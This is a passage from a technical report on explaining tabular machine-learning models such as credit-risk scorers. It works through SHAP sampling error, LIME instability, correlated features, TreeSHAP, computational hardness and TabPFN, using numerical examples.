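on the condition that all the shares together equal v(all) − v(none). The program draws the subsets at random in proportion to their Shapley weights. Subsets with very few known features, or very few unknown ones, therefore come up most often.

A small sample of subsets can produce badly wrong shares. The three-feature example has six subsets besides the empty and full ones. Suppose the program draws only two, "late payments known" and "debt ratio known". The average prediction rises from 0.10 to 0.25 in the first case and to 0.18 in the second, so the fit gives late payments 0.15 and debt ratio 0.08. The shares have to total 0.40, so income gets the remaining 0.17, although its exact share is 0.035. The least important feature now ranks as the most important, and checking the total would not reveal the error because it is still 0.40.

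Nobody would stop at two subsets with three features. With 40 features, though, a sample of 500 subsets covers about one in two billion.

The estimation error depends on the model as well as the number of columns. If features don't interact, each one adds the same amount whatever else is known, and the estimate is exact once the sampled subsets are varied enough to determine every share, as *Shapley Values* (2025) points out. The error in the example arises because late payments and debt ratio interact, and neither sampled subset contains both. When features interact, random error shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of sampled subsets, so halving it takes about four times as many.

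### Faster and more accurate estimates

One improvement that takes little computation is to sample subsets in opposite pairs, an approach that *Shapley Values* also analyses. When the program draws "late payments known", it also takes "debt ratio and income known". The first subset gives late payments a share of 0.15, and the second gives them 0.50 − 0.22 = 0.28. The average of the two is 0.215, which is the exact value. Doing the same for debt ratio gives 0.150, which leaves 0.035 for income, so four subsets reproduce the result of the full calculation. The result is exact because no effect in this example requires all three features at once. Otherwise, some error would remain.

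Another improvement is to avoid drawing the same subset twice. Programs like KernelSHAP typically sample with replacement, according to *Approximate Shapley value estimation using sampling without replacement* (2026). With ten features, the 20 subsets with exactly one feature known or exactly one unknown carry 39% of the total weight, so about 200 of 500 draws would land on those 20. The paper samples without replacement and develops two versions of the bootstrap, a way of measuring uncertainty by resampling, to estimate the variance of the shares. An analyst could then see whether the gap between two bars on a chart is larger than the sampling error.

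Exact Shapley values are also feasible for some models with many features. *Amortized Linear-time Exact Shapley Value for Product-Kernel Methods* (2025) covers models that predict from the similarity between inputs, where the similarity is a product of one factor per feature. On simulated data with 50 features, the exact method took slightly more than two seconds per prediction, while sampling methods took about 30 seconds with only 500 subsets and 100 background rows. At that rate, sampling would take about a week to explain predictions for 20,000 borrowers. The exact method depends on the product form, so a bank couldn't use it on a set of trees or an ordinary neural network.

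For a global chart, the analyst can also use fewer rows. *Correlation-Aware Feature Attribution Based Explainable AI* (2025) found that 20–40% of the rows gave almost the same feature rankings as the full data in much less time. That result is for the importance score the paper proposes, so a SHAP user would have to check whether it holds for SHAP, for instance by comparing the rankings from two separate samples of borrowers.

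### Why LIME's answers vary between runs

LIME generates new altered copies of a case each time it runs, so the same applicant and the same model can get two different explanations. *OptiLIME* (2020) identifies this sampling step as the main source of LIME's instability. *S-LIME* (2021) reports running LIME 100 times on one case from a breast cancer dataset, with 1,000 copies per run and five features per explanation. Only three features appeared consistently, and their order varied.

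Extra columns make this worse in two ways. First, LIME picks its few features from all the columns, and a useless column will correlate slightly with the predictions by chance. With 1,000 copies, the largest chance correlation is typically about 0.04 among three useless columns and about 0.085 among 100. A feature with a real but weak correlation of 0.06 would usually be selected in the first case, but in the second it would often lose its place to a useless column, which would change from run to run.

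The other problem is that distances grow with the number of columns. If each copy differs from the applicant by about one standard deviation in every column, its distance is about the square root of the number of columns. With a kernel width of 1, a copy's weight is then 0.05 for three columns and practically zero for 100, which leaves almost nothing to fit. The lime package prevents this by widening its kernel as columns are added. But in a wide table nearly all the copies are about equally far from the applicant, so they get nearly equal weights and the explanation stops being local. *Statistical stability indices for LIME* (2020) shows a gradient boosting model with 100 features for which LIME's explanations were not informative.

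Using more copies reduces the noise but takes longer, because running the black box takes up most of LIME's computing time. Using fewer copies speeds LIME up, but *BayLIME* (2020) notes that this makes repeated explanations less consistent. Fixing the random seed makes LIME produce the same explanation each time, but it doesn't make that explanation more accurate.

LIME can also be too stable. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020) proves that when LIME sorts numerical columns into ranges, two applicants in the same range on every column get the same explanation, apart from sampling noise. If one range for debt ratio runs from 30% to 45%, LIME does not distinguish 31% from 44%, even if the model's predicted risk jumps at 40%. Yet applicants at 44% and 46% may get quite different explanations.

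An analyst can measure the run-to-run variation by repeating the explanation. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) compares the spread of each feature's scores over repeated runs and identifies the features whose scores are clearly separate from the others. The results for LIME, SHAP and the counterfactual tool DiCE depended little on the number of runs, although on one dataset five runs made the features look somewhat more distinct than they were. A bank could therefore run LIME perhaps ten or twenty times and report only the features that keep their rank.

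### More columns and more rows in real tables

If the arguments above are right, explanations should get worse as tables gain features. Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data*, using 32 real datasets with 4 to 1,776 features. They trained a logistic regression, a random forest and a boosted model on each dataset. They then explained the models' predictions with LIME, KernelSHAP and feature ablation, which replaces one feature at a time with its average and records the change in the prediction.

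The number of features correlated only weakly to moderately with faithfulness and with sensitivity, a measure of how much an explanation changes when the input changes slightly. It correlated most strongly, at 0.71, with the complexity of the explanation, meaning how evenly the importance is spread over the features. Part of that correlation arises because the complexity score can't exceed the natural logarithm of the number of features, which is 1.4 for a table with four features and 7.5 for one with 1,776.

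The benchmark's results also depend on its settings. LIME and KernelSHAP each used 200 samples per explanation on every dataset, which is plenty for four features but can't determine 1,776 separate shares. A larger sample might therefore remove a decline in quality on wide tables, though it would take more computation. Practitioners who keep the same settings for every table will still get the decline.

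LIME was much less sensitive than KernelSHAP. Among models with F1 scores (a measure of classification accuracy) of 90–95%, the average sensitivity was 0.18 for LIME and 1.36 for KernelSHAP on cases that all three models classified correctly. But LIME's faithfulness was generally lower and varied the most. Low sensitivity is useful only if the explanation is also faithful, because an explanation that never changes has zero sensitivity even if it has nothing to do with the model.

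A table can also grow by gaining rows, which has the opposite effect. *Validity of Feature Importance in Low-Performing Machine Learning for Tabular Biomedical Data* (2024) removed either rows or columns from three simulated and six biomedical datasets and compared the importance rankings of random forests before and after. Having too few rows damaged the rankings more than having too few columns. The ranking from a poorly performing model can therefore still be fairly reliable if the cause is missing columns, but it is suspect if the cause is too few rows. The bank with 303 columns would get a less reliable ranking from 500 past borrowers than from 20,000.

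### Two answers for a copied column

More computing reduces sampling error but not the ambiguity that correlated features cause. For example, suppose a model has two features, x₁ and x₂, which are an applicant's debt ratio from two credit bureaus. Both are rescaled so that the average borrower has a value of 0, and the applicant has a value of 1 on both. The model outputs 2 × x₁ and ignores x₂, although x₂ is an exact copy of x₁.

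SHAP has to explain the difference between the applicant's output of 2 and the average of 0. The explanation depends on how the program fills in x₁ when it is given only x₂. If it draws x₁ from randomly chosen borrowers, the average output is 0. If it uses only borrowers who match the applicant on x₂, x₁ must be 1 and the output is 2.

| | Unknown values drawn from all borrowers | Unknown values drawn from matching borrowers |
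|---|---|---|
| Output with nothing known | 0 | 0 |
| Output with x₁ known | 2 | 2 |
| Output with x₂ known | 0 | 2 |
| Output with both known | 2 | 2 |
| **Share of x₁** | **2** | **1** |
| **Share of x₂** | **0** | **1** |

The first answer, called marginal, describes what the model computes. It suits an engineer who wants to know what happens if the second bureau's data feed fails. Nothing happens, because the model never reads x₂. The second answer, called conditional, describes what each column reveals about the output. It gives x₂ a share because a loan officer who can see only x₂ could still predict the score perfectly. However, telling a customer that the second bureau's figure had counted for half of the score would mislead them.

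The marginal calculation includes impossible borrowers, with a debt ratio of 1 at one bureau and 0 at the other. They are harmless here because the model ignores x₂. But a boosted model that uses both columns would have no training data for such borrowers, so its predictions for them could be almost anything, and the shares would depend on those predictions. The conditional calculation avoids impossible borrowers but requires estimating how all the columns vary together, and this gets harder with more columns.

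Few analysts deliberately choose between marginal and conditional Shapley values. According to *Approximate Shapley value estimation using sampling without replacement*, the shap package mainly computes marginal values, while the shapr package estimates conditional ones. Switching packages may therefore change the feature ranking even if the model and data stay the same.

Duplicate columns can also make an important quantity drop out of a chart of top features. If the bank has ten identical debt-ratio columns, each gets a conditional share of 0.2, and an unrelated feature with a share of 0.5 ranks above them all. Scoring the ten columns as one group restores their total of 2. *Correlation-Aware Feature Attribution Based Explainable AI* recommends group scores because its own method may give one member of a tight cluster too much credit. The analyst then has to decide which columns belong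 together, which is easy for ten copies and harder for income, rent and postcode.

Accumulated local effects (ALE) plots are an alternative to partial dependence plots that avoids impossible borrowers. An ALE plot takes only borrowers whose debt ratio is already near a given value, such as 20%, moves that ratio a small step up and down, and records the average change in the prediction. It repeats this across the range of debt ratios and adds up the changes. Islam and colleagues describe ALE plots as faster than partial dependence plots and reasonably reliable with correlated features, though hard to interpret when the correlation is strong.

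### A benchmark has to pick one of the answers

A copied column's importance has two defensible values, so a test of explanation methods can count a correct answer as wrong. Ayad, Bonnier and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Importance Depends on Properties of the Data*, generated 24 small datasets with two features each, varying the correlation between the features and the share of labels they flipped at random. In half of the datasets, only the first feature determined the label, but they still set the second feature's true importance equal to its correlation with the first. An exact copy would therefore have full importance, and the marginal answer of zero would count as an error. They report that SHAP's explanations matched these true values least closely, but that may be due as much to how they defined true importance as to SHAP itself.

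The formula also treats noise oddly. When both features matter, it gives each a true importance of 0.125 with a quarter of the labels flipped and 0.25 with half flipped. But flipping half the labels makes them random, so neither feature can predict them.

On the data without flipped labels, a decision tree and a random forest were both 100% accurate when the second feature was an exact copy of the first. The tree's built-in importance scores for the two features were 1.00 and 0.00, while the forest's were 0.49 and 0.51, so faithful explanations of the two models would have to differ just as much.

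Ayad and colleagues also compared the methods on four real datasets, including one of 1,000 German credit records with 23 features. On the credit data, three versions of SHAP ranked the same ten features as most important, while LIME's top ten included only six of them. It is unsurprising that the SHAP versions agreed, because they all estimate the same quantity.

### Rankings that change when the bank retrains its model

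The bank will refit its model from time to time, and training usually involves some randomness. When columns are correlated, a new random seed alone can change which feature ranks first. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove in *The Attribution Impossibility* that no method can prevent this and still rank every feature faithfully.

Suppose income and debt ratio are equally useful stand-ins for each other, so that one good model relies more on income and another, equally good, relies more on debt ratio. A faithful ranking puts income first for one model and debt ratio first for the other. A stable ranking is the same for both models. A complete ranking has to put one feature ahead of the other. No ranking can be faithful, stable and complete. Caraker and colleagues have checked a proof of this by computer.

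They also estimate how unevenly different kinds of models divide importance between two correlated features. In gradient boosting, the first feature to enter the model gets most of the importance, because later trees fit only the remaining error. Under their assumptions, its importance is 1 / (1 − ρ²) times the other's, where ρ is the correlation. That ratio is about 1.3 for a correlation of 0.5, 2.8 for 0.8 and 10 for 0.95. Random forests fit their trees independently, so importance evens out as trees are added. The lasso may keep one feature and drop the other.

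Correlated features matter particularly to lenders because US law requires them to tell rejected applicants the main reasons for the decision. Caraker and colleagues put the typical correlation between income and debt-to-income ratio in lending data at about 0.7–0.85, and say that over 20 retrainings SHAP can rank each as the top feature about half of the time. The same applicant, with the same data and the same type of model, could then get a different main reason because the random seed changed.

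In a survey of 77 public datasets, 68% had unstable feature-importance rankings. Caraker and colleagues consider that a lower bound, since the survey would have missed many milder cases. The instability is less alarming than it sounds, because features with nearly equal importance swap places most easily, and it would often be sensible to treat them as equal anyway. It does harm when someone has to name a single top reason or keep only the top few columns.

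Conditional SHAP values do not solve the problem when the features have equal causal effects. They give each of the two copies in the earlier example a share of 1, and this result is stable only because the copies are tied.

Caraker and colleagues propose to accept such ties. The analyst trains M models with different seeds, averages the SHAP importance scores, and tests each pair of features with

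Z = |average difference| / (standard deviation of the difference / √M)

If Z is below 1.96, the pair counts as unstable. Suppose that over 25 models, income's importance exceeds debt ratio's by 0.4 percentage points on average, with a standard deviation of 2 points. Then Z = 0.4 / (2 / 5) = 1, and the bank should report the two as tied. Separating these two features would take 68 models by their formula, 2.71 × (standard deviation)² / (difference)². Comparing ten good models, as in Wang and colleagues' simulations, also checks whether a ranking is stable.

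The average describes the group of models, but a customer's score comes from only one of them. If the deployed model relies on income, an average that ranks income and debt ratio equally misdescribes how that customer was scored, even though it is fair to the lending data.

### Do tools disagree more on complex data?

If wide and correlated tables make each explanation less certain, different tools might also agree less on such tables. Ribeiro, Silva and colleagues (2021) tested this most directly, in *Does Dataset Complexity Matters for Model Explainers?*, and concluded that the tools do agree less, but their evidence is much weaker than their conclusion. (This is a different Ribeiro from the one who introduced LIME.)

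The study used 41 popular datasets with yes/no outcomes from OpenML, a public repository. It trained a random forest and a gradient boosting model on each dataset, 82 models in all. Six tools (CIU, Dalex, ELI5, LOFO, SHAP and Skater) then ranked each model's features by importance. LIME was left out because of software incompatibilities. Each dataset was also described by 15 properties, such as the number of features, the balance of classes and the share of numerical columns. A clustering algorithm sorted the datasets into groups of 21, 17 and 3, and the group of three was dropped as too small.

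For each of the 15 possible pairs of the six tools, the researchers calculated Spearman's rank correlation between the two tools' rankings. In the group they call more complex, most correlations were low or negligible and varied little. In the simpler group, the correlations ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive. They inferred that complex data produce complex models, which the tools explain differently.

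The abstract reports 592 rankings, but the methods section reports 492, which matches 82 models times six tools, so 592 is probably a typo.

A more serious problem is that the paper's lists of simple and complex datasets almost reverse its own definitions. The paper describes the complex group as having above-average numbers of features and rows, and the simple group as having below-average numbers. But the simple list at the end of the paper includes Sonar (60 features) and Spambase (57), while the complex list includes Haberman (3) and Banknote Authentication (4).

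The descriptions would fit much better if the two lists were swapped. The group with many numerical columns and unbalanced classes seems to match the software-defect datasets on the "simple" list, and the group with many yes/no and categorical columns the logic puzzles and credit tables on the "complex" list. But swapped labels can't explain everything, because the "complex" list already has the 21 datasets that the complex group is supposed to have. A reader can't tell from the paper which datasets produced which correlations.

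### What chance alone would produce

Chance could also explain the pattern in the correlations, because correlations between random rankings vary more when there are fewer features. The correlation between two random rankings of n features averages 0 and has a standard deviation of 1/√(n − 1), which is 0.71 for three features, 0.58 for four and 0.13 for 60. If two tools rank four features at random, they have a one in six chance of a correlation of at least 0.8, and the same chance of one of −0.8 or below. For 60 features, about 95% of chance correlations lie between −0.26 and 0.26.

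Correlations between short rankings therefore scatter widely and those between long rankings stay close to zero, even if the tools' rankings are unrelated. Ribeiro, Silva and colleagues saw this pattern in their two groups, provided that the widely scattered group contained the narrow tables, as their description implies. The strongly negative correlations in that group also support this explanation, because if simple data made the tools agree, the correlations should move towards 1, not spread out in both directions.

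Ribeiro, Silva and colleagues coloured each point on their charts by the number of features and concluded that this number did not determine the correlations. But chance affects the spread of the correlations while leaving their average at zero, so looking for a trend in their level would not reveal its effect.

Wide tables can also lower the correlation between two tools' rankings when the tools agree on all the important features. For example, both tools may rank the same five features at the top in the same order, but the other features have so little importance that their order is random, which lowers the correlation.

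| Features | Scatter of chance correlations (standard deviation) | Expected correlation if only the top five agree |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.38 | 0.95 |
| 20 | 0.23 | 0.58 |
| 60 | 0.13 | 0.23 |

A practitioner who reads only the top of the chart would see perfect agreement in all three cases, but by Spearman's correlation the tools would seem to agree almost completely on the narrow table and hardly at all on the wide one.

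The study can't separate any effect of data complexity on agreement between tools from the effect of ranking length. A better comparison would count how many of the top five features two tools share and subtract the number expected by chance. Better still, researchers could add columns to a single dataset and measure how agreement changes, which would hold everything else about the data constant.

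### The follow-up on the same datasets

Ribeiro Filho, Cardoso and colleagues (2022), a team that overlaps with the earlier one, came closest to repeating the study in *Explanations Based on Item Response Theory (eXirt)*. They used the same 41 datasets with four kinds of tree model and seven tools, including their own new method. They sorted the datasets again, this time into four groups, and described two of the groups as the most difficult to explain because the tools' rankings differed so much.

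One of the two groups has 14 datasets with many features and unbalanced classes, 13 of which were on the "simple" list in 2021. The later paper still concludes that complex data produce disagreement, but it reverses the classification of most of the wide datasets without mentioning the change. Its grouping fits the earlier paper's descriptions better than the earlier lists do, which adds to the suspicion that those lists contain a mistake.

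Ribeiro Filho and colleagues come closer to recognising the role of ranking length, noting that more features allow more possible rankings, which directly affects the correlations. They also report p-values, the probability of a result at least as strong arising by chance. But they turn a p-value of 0.14 into a "confidence interval" of 86% and treat the result as relatively significant, although it is not significant by the usual threshold of 0.05. Their main charts also compare the new method with each of the six older ones, so a low correlation may only show that the new method is unusual.

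Two of their examples suggest that the tools agree more than the correlations imply. For a model of German credit data, all seven tools ranked loan duration and the status of the applicant's current account near the top. For a model of diabetes, all seven ranked blood glucose and body mass index near the top. The rankings differed mostly among the lower-ranked features, which a bank would rarely use to explain a refusal.

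## What more complex models do to explanations

Changing the model can make the bank's predictions harder to explain, even if its table stays the same. Suppose the bank moves from linear regression to a short decision tree, then to 500 boosted trees, a neural network and TabPFN, a pretrained network for tables. These models get harder for people to follow in roughly that order, but the time needed to compute SHAP values follows a different order. Computing them takes a fraction of a second for the 500 trees, while exact values for a small neural network with 40 features could take years.

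Linear regression is the easiest case. Each feature's share is its weight times the difference between the applicant's value and the average. If the model adds 0.4 points of risk for each point of debt ratio, and the applicant's ratio is 25 points above average, debt ratio's share is 10 points of risk.

### How TreeSHAP handles every subset at once

Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018) introduced TreeSHAP in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*. A slow version would send the applicant down the tree once for each subset of known features. At a test on an unknown feature, it would split the applicant between the two branches in proportion to the training rows that went each way. TreeSHAP does this for all the subsets together.

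The four-row tree from the start of this report shows how. Suppose 20% of past borrowers had two or more late payments, half of those had a debt ratio above 40%, and a quarter of the other 80% had incomes below $30,000. The average prediction is then 7%. The applicant with three late payments, a debt ratio of 45% and an income of $52,000 gets 30%, so SHAP divides the 23-point difference among the features.

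The path to the 30% leaf tests late payments and then debt ratio. The fraction of the applicant that reaches the leaf depends on which of the two features are known.

| Known features on this path | Fraction reaching the 30% leaf |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 |
| Late payments | 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 |
| Debt ratio | 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 |
| Both | 1 |

The path does not test income, so knowing it makes no difference, and these four cases cover all eight subsets. They would still cover every subset if the bank added 300 columns. Knowing late payments raises the fraction by 0.4 if debt ratio is unknown and by 0.8 if it is known. Multiplying the average, 0.6, by the leaf's value of 30 gives late payments 18 points. Repeating this calculation at the other leaves completes the explanation.

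| Leaf | Late payments | Debt ratio | Income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | +18.0 | +9.0 | 0 |
| 12% | +2.4 | −3.6 | 0 |
| 8% | −0.8 | 0 | −0.8 |
| 2% | −1.4 | 0 | +0.2 |
| **Total** | **+18.2** | **+5.4** | **−0.6** |

TreeSHAP does not even list the cases for each path. Shapley weights depend only on how many features are known, so the algorithm keeps one running total for each subset size and updates these totals on the way down. A path of D tests has at most D + 1 sizes, and the work at each leaf is of order D². For T trees with L leaves each, the total is of order

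T × L × D²

TreeSHAP takes T × L × D² steps for T trees with L leaves each and a depth of D. For 500 trees with 32 leaves each and a depth of 5, that is 500 × 32 × 25 = 400,000 steps, regardless of the number of features. The slow version takes T × L × 2^M steps for M features, or about 17 trillion for the same trees with 30 features. Doubling the depth to 10, with 1,024 leaves per tree, multiplies TreeSHAP's steps by 128.

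Lundberg, Erion and Lee's implementation took 0.08 seconds to explain a prediction from a model with 1,000 trees of depth 10 and 100 features. Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019) estimated in *Explainable AI for Trees* that model-agnostic sampling would need almost two days of processor time for a kidney disease dataset with 333 features and 10,745 hospital visits.

### Why this suited gradient boosting

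The developers of XGBoost and LightGBM, two popular boosting libraries, built TreeSHAP into both. Practitioners who already used these libraries could get SHAP values without choosing a number of samples or waiting overnight, and the values were the same on every run.

TreeSHAP also avoids a fault in the libraries' built-in gain score, which can fall when a feature matters more to the model. Lundberg and colleagues give the example of a model that outputs 80 for patients with both a cough and a fever, and 0 for everyone else. They then add 10 to the output for every patient with a cough. With one patient for each combination of symptoms, cough's gain falls from 3,200 to 2,500, because the new tree tests cough first and the largest improvement comes from the later test on fever. For a patient with both symptoms, cough's SHAP value rises from 30 to 35.

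TreeSHAP plausibly helped make SHAP popular. Gradient boosting was the most common type of model among UK financial firms in 2024, and the people Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed named ease of use as their top reason for choosing a method. But neither survey asked whether people chose SHAP for its speed on trees, and SHAP's charts and reputation could have made it popular anyway.

*Quadrature-TreeSHAP* (Wettenstein, Mitchell and Yu, 2026) speeds up the algorithm by replacing the running totals for subset sizes with a probability p that each other feature is known. At the 30% leaf, late payments raise the fraction by 0.8 × (0.5 + 0.5p). The average over all values of p from 0 to 1 is 0.6, the same as before. Eight values of p are enough in practice, even for deep trees, so the work per node hardly depends on depth. On 12 test models, Quadrature-TreeSHAP was 1.06 to 10.59 times as fast as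 TreeSHAP on an ordinary processor.

XGBoost adopted it in June 2026, according to the release notes *3.3.0 (Jun 17, 2026)*. The commands stay the same, and the shap package calls XGBoost's code for these models, so many practitioners will get faster explanations just by updating their software.

### Exact values for different questions

TreeSHAP's values are exact only for its own method of handling unknown features, and that method depends on the order of the tests in the tree. Suppose a model predicts a 30% risk for borrowers with both many late payments and a high debt ratio, and 2% for everyone else. In the bank's data, 10% of borrowers have both problems, 10% have only late payments, 20% have only a high debt ratio, and 60% have neither. A tree can test either feature first and make the same predictions.

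An applicant with both problems scores 25.2 points above the average. The table shows how TreeSHAP divides those points for each tree, and how the marginal and conditional definitions divide them. These two definitions give different results when features are correlated.

| Calculation | Late payments | Debt ratio |
|---|---|---|
| TreeSHAP, tree that tests late payments first | 16.8 | 8.4 |
| TreeSHAP, tree that tests debt ratio first | 12.1 | 13.1 |
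| Marginal (unknown values from all borrowers) | 14.0 | 11.2 |
| Conditional (unknown values from matching borrowers) | 14.9 | 10.3 |

The two trees make the same prediction for every possible borrower, but TreeSHAP ranks the features in opposite orders for the two trees. Wettenstein and colleagues acknowledge this inconsistency and say that practitioners still use this version most because it is fast.

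TreeSHAP can also compute marginal values from a background dataset, and these don't depend on test order. This takes longer as the background grows, and *From Decision Trees to Boolean Logic* (2025) reports that the shap package limits it to 100 background rows. A bank that reports a top reason for each refusal should record which version it used, since the name "TreeSHAP" alone does not identify the calculation.

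### Where exact Shapley values are out of reach

TreeSHAP is fast because it uses the structure of trees, and computer scientists have proved that many other models allow no comparable shortcut. *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* (Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues, 2020) shows that when features are independent, computing SHAP values is about as hard as computing a model's average prediction.

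A tree's average prediction is easy to compute by multiplying each leaf's value by the chance of reaching it and adding the results. The average is harder to compute for logistic regression. With 40 yes/no features, there are about 1.1 trillion possible applicants, and the S-shaped curve that turns the weighted sum into a probability prevents the calculation from being split into a small one for each feature.

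Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues (2025) extend these results in *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values*. In the table below, "efficient" means that computing time grows as a fixed power of the problem's size. "Hard" means that no efficient method can handle all cases unless P = NP, which computer scientists generally assume is false.

| Model and output | Independent features | Conditional values, correlated features |
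|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | Efficient | Hard |
| Single decision tree | Efficient | Hard |
| Many trees, summed output | Efficient | Hard |
| Many trees, yes/no decision | Hard | Hard |
| Logistic regression, probability | Hard | Hard |
| Neural network with sigmoid units | Hard | Hard |

For the three efficient models, marginal values stay efficient to compute even with correlated features. Van den Broeck and colleagues prove that conditional values can be hard to compute even for a model that just outputs one of its own features, when all the other features depend on that one. The difficulty comes from the data alone, so a simpler model would not help.

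How hard the same boosted model is to explain also depends on which output the bank wants explained. TreeSHAP explains the sum of the 500 trees, which is usually in log-odds for a yes/no outcome. Converting that sum to a probability adds the S-shaped curve that makes logistic regression hard to explain, and comparing the probability with a cut-off produces a yes/no decision. The customer asks about this decision, but TreeSHAP's fast explanation covers only the score behind it.

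These proofs concern exact values in the worst case. With ten features, a program can check all 1,024 subsets for any model, and a good estimate is often enough. In *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks*, Marzouk, Bassan and Katz (2025) study networks whose weights and internal signals can only be −1 or +1. They find that exact values are efficient to compute if the layers stay narrow, but remain hard to compute for wide networks, even those with few layers. The number of layers is therefore a poor guide to how hard such a network is to explain.

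### Neural networks on tables

Practitioners with a neural network and more than a few dozen features have to estimate each feature's share of a prediction (its Shapley value) instead of calculating it exactly. KernelSHAP is one method for doing this. FastSHAP trains a second network to produce the estimates directly, and GradientSHAP averages a gradient-based attribution over many reference inputs.

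DeepSHAP works backwards through the network's layers, dividing each unit's output among its inputs. It is fast, but its results can differ from the Shapley values even for one unit. Suppose a unit outputs 2L + D − 1 when that is positive and 0 otherwise, where L is 1 for many late payments and D is 1 for a high debt ratio. An applicant with both gets 2, and a reference applicant with neither gets 0. DeepSHAP divides the 2 in proportion to the weights, giving 1.33 to late payments and 0.67 to debt ratio. The Shapley values are 1.5 and 0.5, because late payments alone raise the output to 1 and a high debt ratio alone leaves it at 0.

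*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes DeepSHAP as exact for networks built from linear layers and units of this kind, with one fixed reference input. The example shows that DeepSHAP can be inexact even under these conditions. An analyst should treat its output as an approximation and check it against a long KernelSHAP run for some predictions.

Another option is to train boosted trees to imitate the network and run TreeSHAP on the trees. Wettenstein and colleagues cite several recent projects that do this. It brings back the speed of TreeSHAP, but the exact values describe the trees, not the network.

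### Pretrained models such as TabPFN

A pretrained tabular model such as TabPFN makes predictions from the bank's data without being trained on it. The bank gives TabPFN its table of past borrowers together with a new applicant, and the network returns a prediction in one pass, using fixed weights that the company Prior Labs trained beforehand on artificial tables. According to Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3* (2026), the version released in May 2026 beat boosted trees tuned for eight hours, on tables with up to a million rows and 200 features. By November a newer version, TabPFN-3.5, was the default, according to PyPI's *TabPFN* page.

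In its last step, TabPFN-3 compares the applicant with the past borrowers, gives each borrower a weight, and predicts from the weighted average of their outcomes. In principle the bank could list the borrowers with the largest weights. But the network compares internal summaries of each row, so the list would not show whether debt ratio or income made a borrower similar to the applicant.

TreeSHAP does not work on such a network, and sampling is slow because every altered applicant needs a new prediction. By default, TabPFN also reprocesses the whole training table each time a program requests predictions. Prior Labs reports that storing the results of that step makes SHAP calculations up to 120 times faster.

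*Real-Time Explanations for Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) introduces ShapPFN, a pretrained model that outputs Shapley values along with its predictions. It took 0.06 seconds, compared with 610 seconds for KernelSHAP. Its predictions were as accurate as those of a similar model without built-in explanations. Its Shapley values accounted for 96% of the variation in KernelSHAP's, but KernelSHAP's values are estimates, so this figure does not measure how close ShapPFN's are to the exact values.

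Pretrained models make one step of SHAP easier. TabPFN accepts blank cells, so SHAP doesn't have to fill them with other borrowers' values. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) estimates conditional Shapley values by leaving the unknown features blank and running TabPFN on the rest.

Removing a column from the whole table also takes little compute, because TabPFN needs no retraining. *Interpretable Machine Learning for TabPFN* (2024) uses this for leave-one-covariate-out importance, which measures how much worse the predictions become without a column. This shows whether the bank needs to collect the column, but not how much the original predictions relied on it, since a correlated column may provide similar information once it is removed.

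Prior Labs' ecosystem includes an add-on for SHAP explanations and feature importance. A bank could therefore move from boosted trees to TabPFN and keep producing SHAP charts, though a different algorithm would compute the SHAP values. TabPFN's paid edition can also convert the model into a smaller network or a set of trees for faster predictions. If the bank deployed the trees, it could use TreeSHAP again to explain the model that scores customers.

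### Measuring how complex a model's behaviour is

Molnar and colleagues propose three measures for judging whether a few charts can describe what a model does. All three require only the model's inputs and outputs.

- The number of features used counts the columns that can change a prediction. The program swaps in values from other rows and checks whether any prediction moves.
- Interaction strength is the share of the variation in the model's predictions that a sum of one-feature curves fails to reproduce. It is 0 if the curves describe the model fully.
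- Main effect complexity is the average number of coefficients needed to approximate each curve with straight segments. It is 1 for a straight line, and curves that vary more count for more.

If f is the model's prediction, g is the sum of the one-feature curves, and f₀ is the average prediction, then

interaction strength = Σ (f − g)² / Σ (f − f₀)²

Molnar and colleagues use accumulated local effects for the curves. For a random forest that predicted bicycle rentals, interaction strength was only 0.06, so the curves reproduced 94% of the variation. For a random forest that predicted properties of superconductors from 81 features, interaction strength was 0.25, so the curves reproduced 75%.

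A model with a high score can still be easy to read. On the superconductor data, a tree with two levels of tests and three features scored 0.22, almost as much as the forest. A person can read that tree in seconds, but one-feature curves describe it badly. The measures are therefore most useful for deciding whether to trust charts of a model that is too large to read. *Multi-Objective Optimization of Performance and Interpretability of Tabular Supervised Machine Learning* (2023) makes a similar point about models with few features, few interactions and effects that only rise or only fall. Such models may still be complex inside, but an analyst can summarise their behaviour accurately in a sentence or two.

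### What one curve or score per feature hides

Suppose the bank lends in euros and dollars to people who earn in either currency. Half of the loans and half of the incomes are in each currency, and the currency of a loan is independent of the currency of the borrower's income. The model has learned that a loan is risky when the two currencies differ.

| | Income in euros | Income in dollars |
|---|---|---|
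| **Loan in euros** | 4% | 20% |
| **Loan in dollars** | 20% | 4% |

The partial dependence plots for loan currency and income currency are both flat at 12%. An analyst who saw only these plots would wrongly conclude that neither feature matters. The interaction strength is 1, which means the features' effect comes entirely from their interaction, and one-feature plots don't show it.

SHAP gives both features a share, but the shares are easy to misread. A borrower with a dollar loan and a euro income scores 8 points above average, and SHAP gives 4 points to each feature. A loan officer might conclude that dollar loans are risky, but for a borrower with a dollar loan and a dollar income, the dollar loan gets −4 points. A chart of average absolute shares shows 4 points for each feature, and permutation importance is high for both. None of these scores shows that the risk comes from the combination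 of loan currency and income currency.

*Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition* (Hiabu, Meyer and Wright, 2023) explains the difference between partial dependence plots and SHAP values by splitting a model into main effects, which involve one feature each, and interactions, which involve several. With this split, a partial dependence plot shows a feature's main effect plus a constant and leaves out its interactions. A feature's SHAP value is its main effect plus an equal share of each interaction it is part of.

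SHAP interaction values, which Lundberg, Erion and Lee introduced with TreeSHAP, separate the two parts. The following table shows this split for the applicant with a 50% predicted risk, whose shares were 0.215, 0.150 and 0.035.

| | Late payments | Debt ratio | Income |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Late payments** | 0.150 | 0.060 | 0.005 |
| **Debt ratio** | 0.060 | 0.080 | 0.010 |
| **Income** | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.020 |

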